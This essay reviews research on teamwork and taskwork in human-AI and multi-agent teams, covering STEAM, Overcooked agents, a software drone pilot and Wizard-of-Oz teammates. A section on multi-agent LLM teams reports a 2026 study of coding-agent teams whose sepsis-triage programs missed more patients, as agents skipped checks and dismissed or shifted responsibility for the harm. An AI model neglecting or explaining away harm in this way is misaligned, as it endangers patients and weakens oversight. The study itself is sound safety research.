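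A change to the attack missions shows the separation of teamwork from taskwork more directly. Expert pilots wanted the company to evade enemy vehicles instead of flying over them. Tambe added one condition that ended the flight plan when any member saw such a vehicle, and the existing teamwork rules then made the whole company stop together. He still had to program the evasive manoeuvres, which were taskwork.

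Tambe evaluated his own system and estimated the effort it saved without building a full alternative. The expert pilots gave favourable reviews after about ten exercises, but he does not report how often teams with and without STEAM completed the same missions. The reuse figures therefore support the claim that teamwork can be separated from the task more strongly than the claim that STEAM was the best way to program teamwork. An engineer also cannot simply add STEAM to a finished agent. Grosz and Kraus had warned that capabilities for collaboration "cannot be patched on", and Tambe agreed, since he had to change how his agents represented goals and plans.

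### STEAM and the ten processes

STEAM appeared four years before the 2001 framework, so Tambe could not have used the framework as a checklist, but some of the matches between the two are close.

| Process | Counterpart in STEAM |
|---|---|
| Mission analysis | None; expert pilots define the missions |
| Goal specification | None; people set the goals |
| Strategy formulation and planning | Agreement on the next step, and replanning after a failure |
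| Monitoring progress toward goals | Checking whether a shared activity is finished or impossible, and telling the others |
| Systems monitoring | Watching for events, such as enemy vehicles, that a programmer has listed as relevant |
| Team monitoring and backup | Noticing an unfilled role and taking it over, but no coaching |
| Coordination | Starting and ending shared activities together |
| Conflict management | The leader decides; there is no negotiation |
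| Motivation and confidence building | None |
| Affect management | None |

The action processes have the best counterparts in these agents. The definition of monitoring progress that the UCSD Department of Psychiatry quotes includes "transmitting progress to team members", which is close to the duty to inform in a joint persistent goal. The transition processes are mostly missing because people did that work before the agents began flying. The interpersonal processes are almost entirely absent. An agent that disagrees with the leader's choice still goes along with it, and Tambe left negotiation for future work.

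In the surveys of human teams, action and interpersonal processes almost always rose and fell together. STEAM's agents, however, coordinate and cover for each other without anything that resembles encouragement, so a team can coordinate well without interpersonal processes.

### Good at the game, bad with people

A program can also learn to do a job with a partner without anyone writing rules for teamwork. Researchers often study this with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and serve soup in a shared kitchen. In self-play, a program learns by playing many games with copies of itself.

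Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Carroll and colleagues attribute the advantage of the agents trained with the human model to adapting to their partner. An agent has little reason to learn this in self-play, because its partner always plays as it does.

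Copies of one program have the most similar mental models possible. More similar models went with better performance in human pairs, so by that standard two copies are an ideal crew. But much of what the copies share is conventions particular to them, like the order in which each human drone crew listed its limits. A shared model helps the team that has it but may be useless or misleading to a newcomer.

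*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that a person playing with the agents from the 2019 work could stop them from making progress, even in the simplest kitchen, by putting plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners, or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, although they could do every step needed to make more soup. They may have mastered taskwork but not teamwork. They might equally have stalled because plates on several counters were unfamiliar, in which case their taskwork was more brittle than their scores suggested.

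Later work suggests that both problems are real. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people in one kitchen, only CoMeDi scored higher on average than an expert human partner, and the margin was barely statistically significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) took CoMeDi and several other methods that train in a single kitchen and tested them in 100 new kitchens. All of them failed, even though their partners were other programs. A new method, CECP, which varies both the partners and the kitchens during training, did better than the older methods, including one that varies only the kitchens. The researchers also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two of the original kitchens, and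 report that CECP coordinated better with unfamiliar people than the others.

An agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners, at least in a simple game, but a high score with copies of itself is no evidence that it has. STEAM's rules worked across tasks but may not work with unfamiliar partners, because all its agents used the same rules and message format. Tambe noted that they might need a common language to communicate with other kinds of agent.

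### Nine agents and nobody checking

Today's agents usually run on large language models, and developers can assign them roles in plain English. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether teams of such agents act as safely as one agent working alone. The agents in each team shared a goal and ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiments with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

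In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to build a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the program on another 100 records. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

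The teams' programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only about one and five points lower with two of the weaker models. In a second task, to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (three points) and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will act from how capable the model is, or from a single task. Because the two goals conflicted, missing more sepsis cases also saved money, so these gaps do not mean that the teams were worse at programming.

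#### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which Darley and Latané described in a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested the program and noticed harm less often than single agents. When they noticed harm, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents explained the harm away or treated it as somebody else's problem.

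Single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams, averaged over the five models. After the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not randomly assign which teams tested. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's results, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

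The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence, since the researchers chose the structure. They gave some teams a group chat, which helped the two most capable models somewhat, but not reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Appointing one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by about 26 points on average, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification apparently worked in a different way, because it made the agents more cautious without making them check more.

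In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the model that showed the clearest gap, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. Other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

#### What this suggests about human-team findings

In the terms of the 2001 framework, the coding agents did their taskwork but left out much of the monitoring and backup. A similar failure occurred in Tambe's early exercises, when the orders assigned no scout and the helicopters kept waiting for a scouting report. STEAM could repair this because a programmer had listed scouting as a necessary role. In the coding teams, no agent had the role of checking the whole system until the researchers created it. The framework includes terms for the missing work but no process for deciding who is responsible for it. The "Big Five"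 come closer because they include leadership.

A finding about people thus gave the researchers a useful hypothesis about machines, and the remedy it suggested mostly worked. Still, people and agents may fail to step in for different reasons. A bystander may hold back for fear of embarrassment, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so they often want an agent to stay within its assigned part. Running all nine agents on one model did not prevent the failure either, as they had separate instructions and could not see each other's reasoning.

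### Adding a person

None of this work on language models tested a team with human members, and a human teammate would break several of its assumptions. STEAM estimates what teammates know by assuming that all agents in the same place can see the same things, but a photographer concentrating on the camera may miss an altitude shown on the screen. The penalty for sending a message is also harder to set, because an interruption that would be harmless one minute could spoil a picture the next. A person may also give up on a target without telling anyone, although the software depends on teammates reporting this.

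People would also have trouble predicting what the software will do, and advocates of designing for interdependence consider such predictability essential to coordination. Drawing on a workshop of 70 researchers, about half of them from the social sciences, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) that lessons from human teams remain relevant but that AI makes coordination harder. Human colleagues have reputations and are accountable for their mistakes, which helps others decide how far to rely on them. AI systems lack these cues, and people often misjudge when a system will fail.

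It is unclear whether naming a safety lead would help a mixed team as much. A human lead could know things the agents do not, but would have to keep up with eight agents that can write code faster than anyone can read it. If the lead were software, the human members might ignore its warnings, or stop checking for problems because they assumed it would catch them all.

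## Laboratory experiments with working software teammates

Researchers at Arizona State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have tested a crew in which software flies the drone, working with a human navigator and a human photographer. Unlike STEAM's helicopter pilots, the software had teammates who did not share its rules for communicating, so the experiments can show how a software teammate affects the teamwork of the people around it.

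### A program in the pilot's seat

The Air Force team built the pilot in ACT-R, a general computer model of how people perceive, remember and learn skills. Researchers extend ACT-R with knowledge of a particular task. According to Cooke and colleagues, the pilot had 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Separate parts of the program interpreted messages, composed replies, flew the drone and kept track of the situation for the other parts. The pilot could read misspelled and ungrammatical messages.

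It could also fly. In 120 test runs with simple software agents, it scored 889 out of 1,000 for the pilot's own performance, a measure that deducts points for warnings, alarms and departures from the route. Untrained human pilots later averaged 765.

The crews communicated by text chat, partly because the program handled text better than speech. To test the effect of chat on all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues first compared ten crews that typed with ten that talked. The crews that talked scored consistently higher, but not significantly so. In the crews that typed, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message, and shorter delays went with better scores. Asking for information involves this delay twice. A photographer who asks for the altitude has to wait for the pilot to open the request, and then has to open the answer. If the pilot reports the altitude unasked, the delay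 occurs only once.

When members of the project rehearsed with the program, it had trouble with the many ways people phrase things. The researchers therefore gave participants a template for their messages to the pilot. They considered improving the program's comprehension further but were more interested in how the crew would interact.

### Software, novice and expert pilots

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared three kinds of crew, ten of each. One had the software pilot, and another had a human pilot who was as new to the task as the other participants. In the third, an experimenter flew the drone as an expert and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Cooke and colleagues give detailed figures in their 2016 report, apparently for the same thirty crews, each of which flew five missions.

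| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Score per target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
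| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that crews with the software pilot performed as well over a whole mission as crews with a novice. The crews with the software pilot had a higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ten crews of each kind are too few to establish that the two were equal. Crews with the software pilot also scored lower on the last mission than on the first, while crews with the expert pilot improved.

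On four missions the software did not interact with its teammates, even when they sent well-structured messages in good time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores from those missions as missing and estimated them statistically. This is reasonable for studying how a working software pilot affects a crew, but anyone deciding whether to use the program would count those missions as failures.

The score per target shows more clearly where the software's crews fell behind. It starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for each second the drone spends within range of the target, and by another 200 if the crew misses the picture. The software's crews averaged 46 points less per target than the novices' crews, equivalent to spending 46 more seconds at every target or missing an extra picture at roughly one target in four or five.

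The software's own score fell from 889 in the test runs to 608 with human teammates. The self-play agents in the kitchen game showed a similar pattern, doing well with copies of themselves and worse with people. But technical faults could also have lowered the software's score. Its results varied about three times as much as the novices', which suggests that it flew some missions very badly. The pilot's score also partly depends on teammates, because a pilot who gets the next waypoint late may leave the route through no fault of their own.

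The expert's crews did best on almost everything, which shows how much one member can matter. However, the expert was better at both the pilot's individual job and sharing information, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from teamwork and how much from taskwork.

### Telling and asking

Researchers on this task call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes effective communication as anticipating what teammates need and pushing it before being asked.

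In crews with a novice pilot, members' questions about one another's status fell by almost half between the first mission and the last, presumably because members had learned what to report and when. Questions also became less frequent in the expert pilot's crews, but not in the software pilot's crews, where they stayed at the same level. The software pilot's crews also volunteered the fewest status updates and had to repeat their requests most often.

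The software pilot could ask for what it needed to fly, but it did not work out in time what its two teammates needed from it. For instance, it might request the speed limit for the next target without telling the photographer that the drone had levelled out. Under the 2001 framework, this is poor coordination, probably caused by poor team monitoring. To report the altitude at a useful moment, a pilot has to notice that the photographer is preparing to take a picture. A pilot who monitors only the aircraft will know the altitude but have no reason to report it at that moment.

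Cooke and colleagues had predicted that the program would do better on its own than as a team player. They expected it to send and request information at the wrong times, interrupt at bad moments, give little backup and fail to adapt to differences between teammates. The counts of updates and questions support the prediction about timing, but they do not measure backup.

The human members may have become less forthcoming too. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, attribute this to entrainment, in which teammates come to match the timing and content of one another's messages. If the pilot volunteers nothing and responds only to certain phrases, the photographer has little reason to keep offering information. The whole crew then shares less, even though two of its three members are people capable of sharing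 more.

The 2016 figures alone do not establish this. They cover the whole crew, so a silent pilot would lower the number of updates even if the other two members behaved as usual. The template may also have discouraged people from writing anything it did not include. Although Cooke and colleagues say that the software's crews pulled information more than they pushed it, those crews asked fewer questions than either kind of all-human crew. The figures are more consistent with a crew that communicated little and did not learn to anticipate than with one that kept asking.

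The disadvantage was greatest when something unexpected happened. The odds of coping with a surprise, such as a new target, were about four times as high for the expert's crews as for the novices', and about seven times as high as for the software's. The novice and software crews did not differ significantly. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that when conditions changed, crews with a software pilot made few changes to their communication, their use of the controls or the drone's flight. Novice crews also changed their communication little, but adjusted the controls and the flight more. The expert's crews adapted all three.

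### What a language model would change

Johnson and colleagues think the software harmed its crews because its ability to communicate and coordinate was limited, not because it was artificial. The experiment tested only one program, so it cannot confirm this, but the program's need for a template supports their view. That need reflects how well one cognitive model understood English in the mid-2010s, not whether machines in general can take part in teamwork.

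Today's language models can understand most of what a photographer might type, so a crew with one as its pilot could work without the template. It is less certain that they would volunteer the right information. The coding agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied wrote fluent English, but in teams they often failed to check work that no particular agent was responsible for. A language model acting as pilot might similarly answer every question about the altitude correctly but not report it until the photographer asked.

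Researchers could help separate these problems by replacing the program with a language model while keeping the novice and expert conditions. If the new pilot understood its teammates but the crew still did not learn to anticipate, poor comprehension could not explain the failure. Researchers could then instruct the same model to volunteer information in some crews and not in others, and count the two human members' messages separately. Any difference in how much the humans volunteered would be much better evidence of entrainment than the 2016 figures.

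### Failures of the aircraft and of the agent

The Arizona researchers next studied what crews do when technology fails. Because working software does not fail on cue, they had a hidden experimenter play the software pilot. They distinguished automation failures, such as a blank display, from autonomy failures, in which the agent misunderstands a message or does the wrong thing.

The two failures require different responses from the crew. If the photographer's display goes blank, a teammate can read out the missing figures. If the agent applies the altitude for the wrong target, someone has to notice and keep correcting it. Both would call for team monitoring and backup in a human crew, but people may find confusion harder to recognise in software than in a human teammate, or may give up on the software sooner.

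*Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 22 crews, in which low-performing crews trusted the agent less than medium- and high-performing crews did. Distrust may have made crews perform worse, or crews with bad scores may have blamed the agent. Lematta (2019) found that high-performing crews interacted in more varied ways. When the agent failed, the best crews also asked more questions and volunteered more information than they did in normal flight. Frequent questions can therefore be a sign that a crew is dealing with a problem, even if they suggest poor anticipation on a routine mission.

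### Training a crew to volunteer information

Johnson and colleagues designed a form of training based on entrainment. They assigned ten crews to this coordination training, ten to training about the agent's limitations and ten to ordinary training. Each crew had two participants and a hidden experimenter who played the software pilot. The pilot waited 60 seconds before asking for missing information or sending its own in ordinary training, and 20 seconds in coordination training. This difference lasted for one 40-minute practice mission, after which every crew flew five missions with the same standard pilot.

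Johnson, Demir and colleagues report in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that crews with coordination training volunteered more information for each request they made than other crews. Crews asked for information about equally often regardless of training, so the higher ratio probably came from more volunteering. Crews with coordination training also handled targets more efficiently than those with ordinary training, but not significantly more efficiently than those taught about the agent's limitations.

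This is better evidence for entrainment than the comparison of software, novice and expert pilots, because everyone had the same pilot after training. But some of the improvement may have come from the slides in coordination training rather than the pilot's example, since the slides explained who had access to what information and encouraged members to share it.

Crews with coordination training overcame more failures of the agent than crews with ordinary training, but did no better than the others on equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, and training about the agent's limitations to help with agent failures. The training about limitations, which warned participants that the agent was still in development and made mistakes, and encouraged them to persist, did not improve performance. Because the benefit of coordination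 training for agent failures was unpredicted and came from ten crews, it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a training course around it.

Participants who had been warned did report more trust in the agent after the fifth mission than those who had not. The difference appeared in answers to a single question about whether they trusted the pilot. A longer questionnaire about its ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference. Perhaps the warning made them more forgiving of mistakes without changing what they thought of the agent.

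Designers can also make software more proactive at its own job. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a flight simulator study in which an automated pilot and a human operator without pilot training searched for ships together. Flying over enemy ships damaged the aircraft. One version of the automated pilot needed the human to intervene to prevent this, while the other avoided the ships by itself. The second version led to less damage and more predictable team performance, but longer missions. This kind of initiative differs from volunteering information because it removed the need to coordinate about avoiding ships, whereas a photographer who needs a level aircraft still has to know when it will be level.

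### Software that advises on teamwork

Software can also take on teamwork without doing any of the taskwork. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes an experiment with two programs, RITA and ATLAS, that advised human teams on how to work together. Teams of three had to find and dispose of bombs in a virtual world built in the video game Minecraft. Each team had one advisor, which tracked the members' movements, messages and tool use and sent them text suggestions. It might point out that one member lacked information the others had, or prompt someone to help a teammate. The designers kept it from solving the task, so it had no information about the area that the team had not already discovered and could not tell members where to go.

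The task made members depend on one another. Disposal tools came in three colours, but nobody could carry more than two colours. Some bombs needed all three in a fixed order, and applying the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a member with red and blue tools had to make sure somebody with green was nearby before starting. Teams had ten minutes in the field, but the clock stopped whenever they voted to return to a shop to plan and buy tools. This gave the task unusually distinct action and transition phases.

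The advisors' role was close to the coaching that the 2001 framework counts as backup. However, they do not clearly qualify as artificial teammates, because the members could ignore every suggestion and still dispose of the bombs, whereas the drone crew could not take pictures without its pilot.

#### Profiles of taskwork and teamwork potential

The researchers wanted to know whether a team's make-up affected how it saw itself and its advisor. They estimated each person's taskwork potential from questionnaires on sense of direction and on video game experience. They estimated teamwork potential from a test of reading emotions in photographs of eyes and from questionnaires on sociable dominance and on attitudes to working in groups. A person counted as having high potential in either area if they scored above the median on at least two of its measures, and the majority of members determined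 the team's profile.

Of the 1,095 missions analyzed, teams with low potential in both areas played 446, and teams with high potential in both played only 92.

After each mission, members rated their team's processes using questions from Mathieu and colleagues' questionnaire, and they also reported how much they trusted and valued the advisor.

Teams with high potential in either area rated their own processes more favourably than teams with low potential in both. Teamwork potential accounted for about 10% of the variation in the combined ratings of the team, and taskwork potential for about 5%. Both were also associated with better ratings of the advisor, accounting for about 6% and 4% of the variation, respectively. Teams with high potential in both areas were especially likely to think the advisor had improved their coordination and their score.

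These results give modest support to separating taskwork from teamwork, since each kind of potential predicted something that the other did not. They do not show that skilled teams used the advice better. Sociable people who like working in groups may rate everyone more highly, including software. The analysis also treated the missions as independent, although only 276 people took part and one played 131 times. The uncertainty is therefore larger than reported. Most participants were young men, which limits how far the findings apply to other teams.

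The advisors also did not clearly improve performance over what might be expected of human-only teams. This may be partly due to how they communicated. Their messages popped up during a time-limited task, and team members could answer only by choosing from a list. The advisors also kept no record of people's earlier missions, so a veteran could get the same elementary advice as a beginner. Better language software could remove some of these obstacles, as with the drone pilot's template.

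#### Whether the team includes the advisor

Teams that scored higher rated their own processes higher, but their ratings of the advisor did not differ significantly from those of other teams. Members may have seen the advisor as outside the team, deserving neither credit nor blame. Or they may have seen it as a member but judged it by different standards.

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, also found a mismatch between ratings and results. In teams that ranged from all-human to all-AI, members' perceptions of team cognition did not predict performance. The bomb disposal teams' process ratings also don't show whether members counted the advisor as part of "our team", so a good rating is not evidence that the advisor had become part of the team's work.

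## Experiments in which a person plays the machine

The drone experiments could not show whether crews coordinated poorly with the software pilot because it was a machine or because it was bad at teamwork. Researchers can separate the two explanations with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates what the participants take to be a machine. The researchers decide what the supposed machine can do, so they can hold its competence fixed and change only what participants believe it to be. They can also change only the machine's job in the team while participants' belief about it stays the same.

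### Why researchers fake the machine

Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Vero*, trace the Wizard of Oz method to the early 1980s, when experimenters simulated computers that understood ordinary language because real ones barely could. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be an old man working props behind a screen. Researchers typically use the method when the technology does not exist, when they cannot get it, or when they want to know how people would react to it before anyone pays to build it.

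The alternatives have other weaknesses. Researchers can watch people work with a real robot in a hospital or a factory, but they need the robot, and they can rarely isolate one of its features. They can also use vignettes, in which people react to a described or filmed situation. In *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, Larson (2021) used vignettes to develop her questionnaires. She showed each of 365 online workers a video of one of eight machines, including the humanoid robot Pepper and robots from *Interstellar* and *Star Wars*, and asked them to imagine it joining a team they had belonged to. Vignettes are cheap, but people may be wrong about how they would react.

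Schecter and colleagues describe a version that needs only the video-conferencing program Zoom. A trained assistant joins the call behind an animation, which can appear to listen or wave, and talks to the team in an ordinary human voice. Schecter and colleagues share the animations, an introductory video and training materials, so a laboratory without a programmer can run the same kind of study.

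A Wizard-of-Oz study can show how people respond to a machine that behaves in a given way, but not what machines can do. A script limits what the hidden person says, but that person still understands half-finished sentences and recognizes jokes. Today's language models could hold much of the conversation, so researchers have less need for a hidden person than they did in 2021. A script still gives tighter control, because a language model may word its advice differently, or make different mistakes, from one team to the next.

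### Vero

Larson's main experiment, unusually, manipulates the distinction between taskwork and teamwork directly. She put 149 people, students at a university in the American Midwest and members of the public, in 63 teams of two or three. Each team worked through three rounds over Zoom, the first with only human members. The participants then watched a video of about five minutes introducing Vero, an "artificially intelligent" teammate that worked with them for the other two rounds.

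Each round had two ten-minute tasks. One was a survival problem. For example, a team imagined that it had landed on the Moon about 200 miles from where it should be, and ranked 15 pieces of equipment by how much they would help. Larson scored the ranking by how far it was from an expert's. In the other task, the team thought of as many uses as it could for an everyday object, and she scored the ideas on number, range and originality. Participants had done all the tasks alone about a week earlier.

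Larson randomly assigned each team one of three versions of Vero. The taskwork version supplied facts about the equipment, opinions on the ranking and ideas for using the object. The teamwork version encouraged the team, kept it on the task, tried to draw out information that only one member had, and calmed disagreements. Its lines included "Everyone on the team should share their ideas!" and "Let's hear from someone who hasn't spoken in a while!" The combined version did both. The assistants who played Vero practised for about ten hours before they met a real team.

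The two versions of Vero differed in what they talked about. A remark about whether a mirror is useful on the Moon is part of the ranking job, while a remark about who has not spoken yet is about how the members do that job together. The usual test, whether a member is dealing with a thing or a teammate, does not separate the two versions, because both only talked to teammates.

#### Did participants notice, and did they believe it?

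After the last round, participants rated how much taskwork and how much teamwork Vero had done, each from 1 to 5. Larson based the questions on the 2001 framework. The table also includes the main effects on the teams.

| | Taskwork only | Teamwork only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vero's taskwork, as members rated it | 4.10 | 2.83 | 4.31 |
| Vero's teamwork, as members rated it | 2.01 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
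| Vero's performance, agency and expertise, as members rated them | 3.91 | 2.85 | 3.93 |
| Liking for Vero, compared with the taskwork version | – | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| Survival score in the last round, compared with the taskwork version (standard deviations) | – | −1.54 | −0.12 |

The manipulation worked, though not perfectly. Members of the teamwork-only teams still rated Vero's taskwork close to the middle of the scale, perhaps because they saw a reminder to get on with the ranking as help with the task itself.

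Most participants also believed that Vero was a machine, with 93% saying it was most likely technology rather than a human. In answer to a more detailed question, 40% thought it was an artificially intelligent teammate, 38% a "smart" chatbot of the kind found on company websites, and only 5% a human posing as an AI. But Larson did not measure whether participants accepted Vero as a teammate. In the recordings, some teams wanted to keep Vero for everything and others found it useless.

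### What the teams objected to

Before working with Vero, all three groups had similar expectations of it, with average ratings between 3.62 and 3.72 on the questions about performance, agency and expertise. By the end, the ratings had risen slightly in the teams whose Vero did taskwork and fallen to 2.85 in the teams whose Vero did only teamwork. Those teams also liked Vero less and thought its knowledge less credible.

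Larson concludes that the problem with the teamwork-only version of Vero was its lack of taskwork, and that teams would accept advice on their discussion from a machine that also knew about the task. The evidence is the combined version, which gave the same kind of advice about sharing ideas and hearing from quiet members. Teams liked it almost exactly as much as the version that gave no such advice. Leslie DeChurch, who supervised the dissertation, came close to a different reading, that people resent a machine that tells them how to work together. In a 2023 interview with PERSONALquarterly, a German personnel journal, she said that people appreciate AI when it contributes to the task but are "not really willing" to let it tell them how to interact.

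With about 21 teams per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small dislike of the advice. The estimated difference in liking between the combined and taskwork versions was 0.07 points, but with the margin of error, it could plausibly be a drop of about 0.4. The drop for the teamwork-only version was much larger, at more than a full point.

The experiment also leaves open whether the objection had anything to do with machines. No team received a human newcomer who knew nothing about the task and kept urging people to speak up, and such a person might have been just as unpopular. Larson writes that people are generally willing to let some human members mainly look after the discussion, but she did not test this. Strangers with ten minutes to rank 15 objects might not want a facilitator of any kind. The assistants' timing was also sometimes poor, because they had to find the right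 line in a script while the conversation moved on. Larson also suggests that some prompts may have seemed to single people out for doing something wrong.

#### Effects on performance and on the humans' own teamwork

The performance results are harder to interpret. On the survival problem, teams with the teamwork-only version scored about one and a half standard deviations lower than teams with the taskwork version, a very large difference. But the taskwork version had information and opinions about the items the team was ranking, so a team could raise its score by taking the advice. On the creative task, which had no correct answer to pass on, there was no detectable difference between the three versions.

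Every team had some version of Vero from the second round on, so Larson could not tell whether the teamwork-only version helped teams a little, had no effect or hindered them. She could isolate the effect of adding teamwork advice to the same task knowledge by comparing the combined version with the taskwork version. The advice did not measurably improve performance, although the combined version talked considerably more.

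The advice did not visibly improve members' ratings of their own teamwork either. Larson gave them a short form of Mathieu and colleagues' questionnaire, and the scores did not differ between the three versions. This is weak evidence that the advice failed, because the questionnaire barely distinguished between teams. In the two rounds with Vero, differences between teams accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in process ratings, compared with 2% for coordination among the supermarket workers. They accounted for 42% of the variation in liking for Vero, which means that members of the same team broadly agreed about the machine.

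One result suggests that task knowledge can change teamwork more than advice about teamwork. After their first round with Vero, teams whose version did taskwork were more likely to report that they had changed their roles, refocused their efforts or worked with one another differently. The difference was 0.42 points on a five-point scale, and it was no longer significant after the last round. People may reorganise around a new source of answers, as the nuclear operators did when a computer took over their emergency procedures.

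A pilot study with twelve student teams produced slight evidence about another process, conflict management. The supposed AI, then called ATLAS, was meant to help with the rankings, but one participant wrote, "We only used it for disagreements or when we were at a loss." Larson had not intended this use, and suggests that disagreements may have been easier to settle with an adviser whose feelings nobody could hurt. This is a single comment, but it suggests that at least some people will use a machine to resolve conflicts without being told to.

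#### Expectations before the machine arrives

Larson also studied the team's transactive memory system, its members' shared understanding of who knows what and whose knowledge they can rely on. Earlier research on human teams had found that members keep using their existing system when a newcomer arrives. Larson expected the same with Vero, but members' general expectations of Vero, rather than how well their system had worked in the first round, predicted how they expected Vero to fit in.

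The questions may explain much of why a finding about human teams appears not to carry over to Vero. Participants answered both sets of questions about Vero in the same survey, straight after the video, and someone who expected Vero to be an expert would naturally also expect its knowledge to be credible. The participants' answers about the human team came from an earlier survey about different teammates.

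Participants also expected teamwork to be worse with Vero. They rated the credibility of their human teammates' knowledge at 4.15 and expected 3.61 for Vero's. They rated coordination in the human team at 4.24 and expected 3.39 for the team with Vero. However, they had just worked with their human teammates and had seen Vero only on video, so they might have had some of the same doubts about a human stranger. After two rounds of work with Vero, the coordination rating had risen to 3.64.

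### Warmth and competence

Vero's teamwork-only version may have been unpopular because it gave people little evidence that it was good at anything. Research by the same group supports this explanation. People quickly judge one another's warmth (their intentions) and competence (their ability), and *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) examined whether these judgements also predict how receptive people are to an AI teammate.

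They divided receptivity into three parts, following a model of how human teams receive newcomers. Reflection means adapting the team's routines to the newcomer. Knowledge utilisation means recognising and using what the newcomer knows. Psychological acceptance means liking the newcomer and regarding it as a valuable member. On the drone crew, a navigator might send the altitude limits at a different time to suit the software, rely on its fuel estimates, and still not want it on the crew.

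Harris-Watson and colleagues ran a vignette study, in which people imagined one of eight AI teammates joining their team, and a Wizard-of-Oz study with laboratory teams. In both, perceived warmth and competence affected how receptive people were to the AI, but competence was particularly important for accepting the AI and using its knowledge. In the laboratory teams, people who accepted the AI more also thought the team had better prospects.

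People seem to choose human colleagues differently. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite research in which people preferred to work with "lovable fools" over "competent jerks". If that priority is reversed for machines, designers should not expect a friendly manner to make up for a machine's poor work, even though it often does for a person's. But the contrast comes from separate studies with different tasks and measures, and choosing a colleague for a long project differs from being assigned one by an experimenter. To show that the priority reverses, researchers would need to give teams the same newcomer and tell some that it was a person and others that it was a machine.

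### One navigator, as a human and as a robot

Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, made this kind of comparison with a navigator in a search-and-rescue task. Two participants and the navigator searched a partly burning virtual building for victims. The mission commander led the search and recorded the victims' locations. The safety officer watched the level of a toxic gas and decided whether a room was safe to enter. The navigator gave directions only when asked.

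Every team worked with both a human and a robot navigator, in five three-minute trials each. The human was a researcher who posed as another participant and wore dummy recording equipment. An experimenter behind a curtain played the robot's recorded instructions. Both navigators gave the same information, so the team should have had no practical reason to prefer either. Spenceley and Mehta report 22 teams in their abstract, but 21 teams and 42 participants in their methods section.

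They recorded the electrical activity of each participant's brain with 32 electrodes. They used one person's recording to estimate mental workload and how much the person was thinking about others. They used both recordings to estimate synchrony, which is how consistently one participant's brain waves led or lagged behind the other's.

They call the individual measures "taskwork" and synchrony "teamwork". By taskwork they mean a member's own mental abilities, such as working memory and self-control, whereas Marks and colleagues mean work on the task itself, such as recording a victim's position. The only individual measure that changed concerned social thinking, which is closer to what teamwork requires, so someone who reads that the robot altered "taskwork" might wrongly conclude that the commander got worse at finding or recording victims.

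#### What changed and what did not

Mission commanders trusted the robot navigator less than the human one, although it performed equally well. Safety officers' trust did not differ significantly between the two navigators, perhaps because they had little to do with the navigator. Neither role reported a significant change in trust in the team as a whole or in mental effort. Teams found an average of 4.7 victims with the human and 4.2 with the robot, a difference that could easily be chance.

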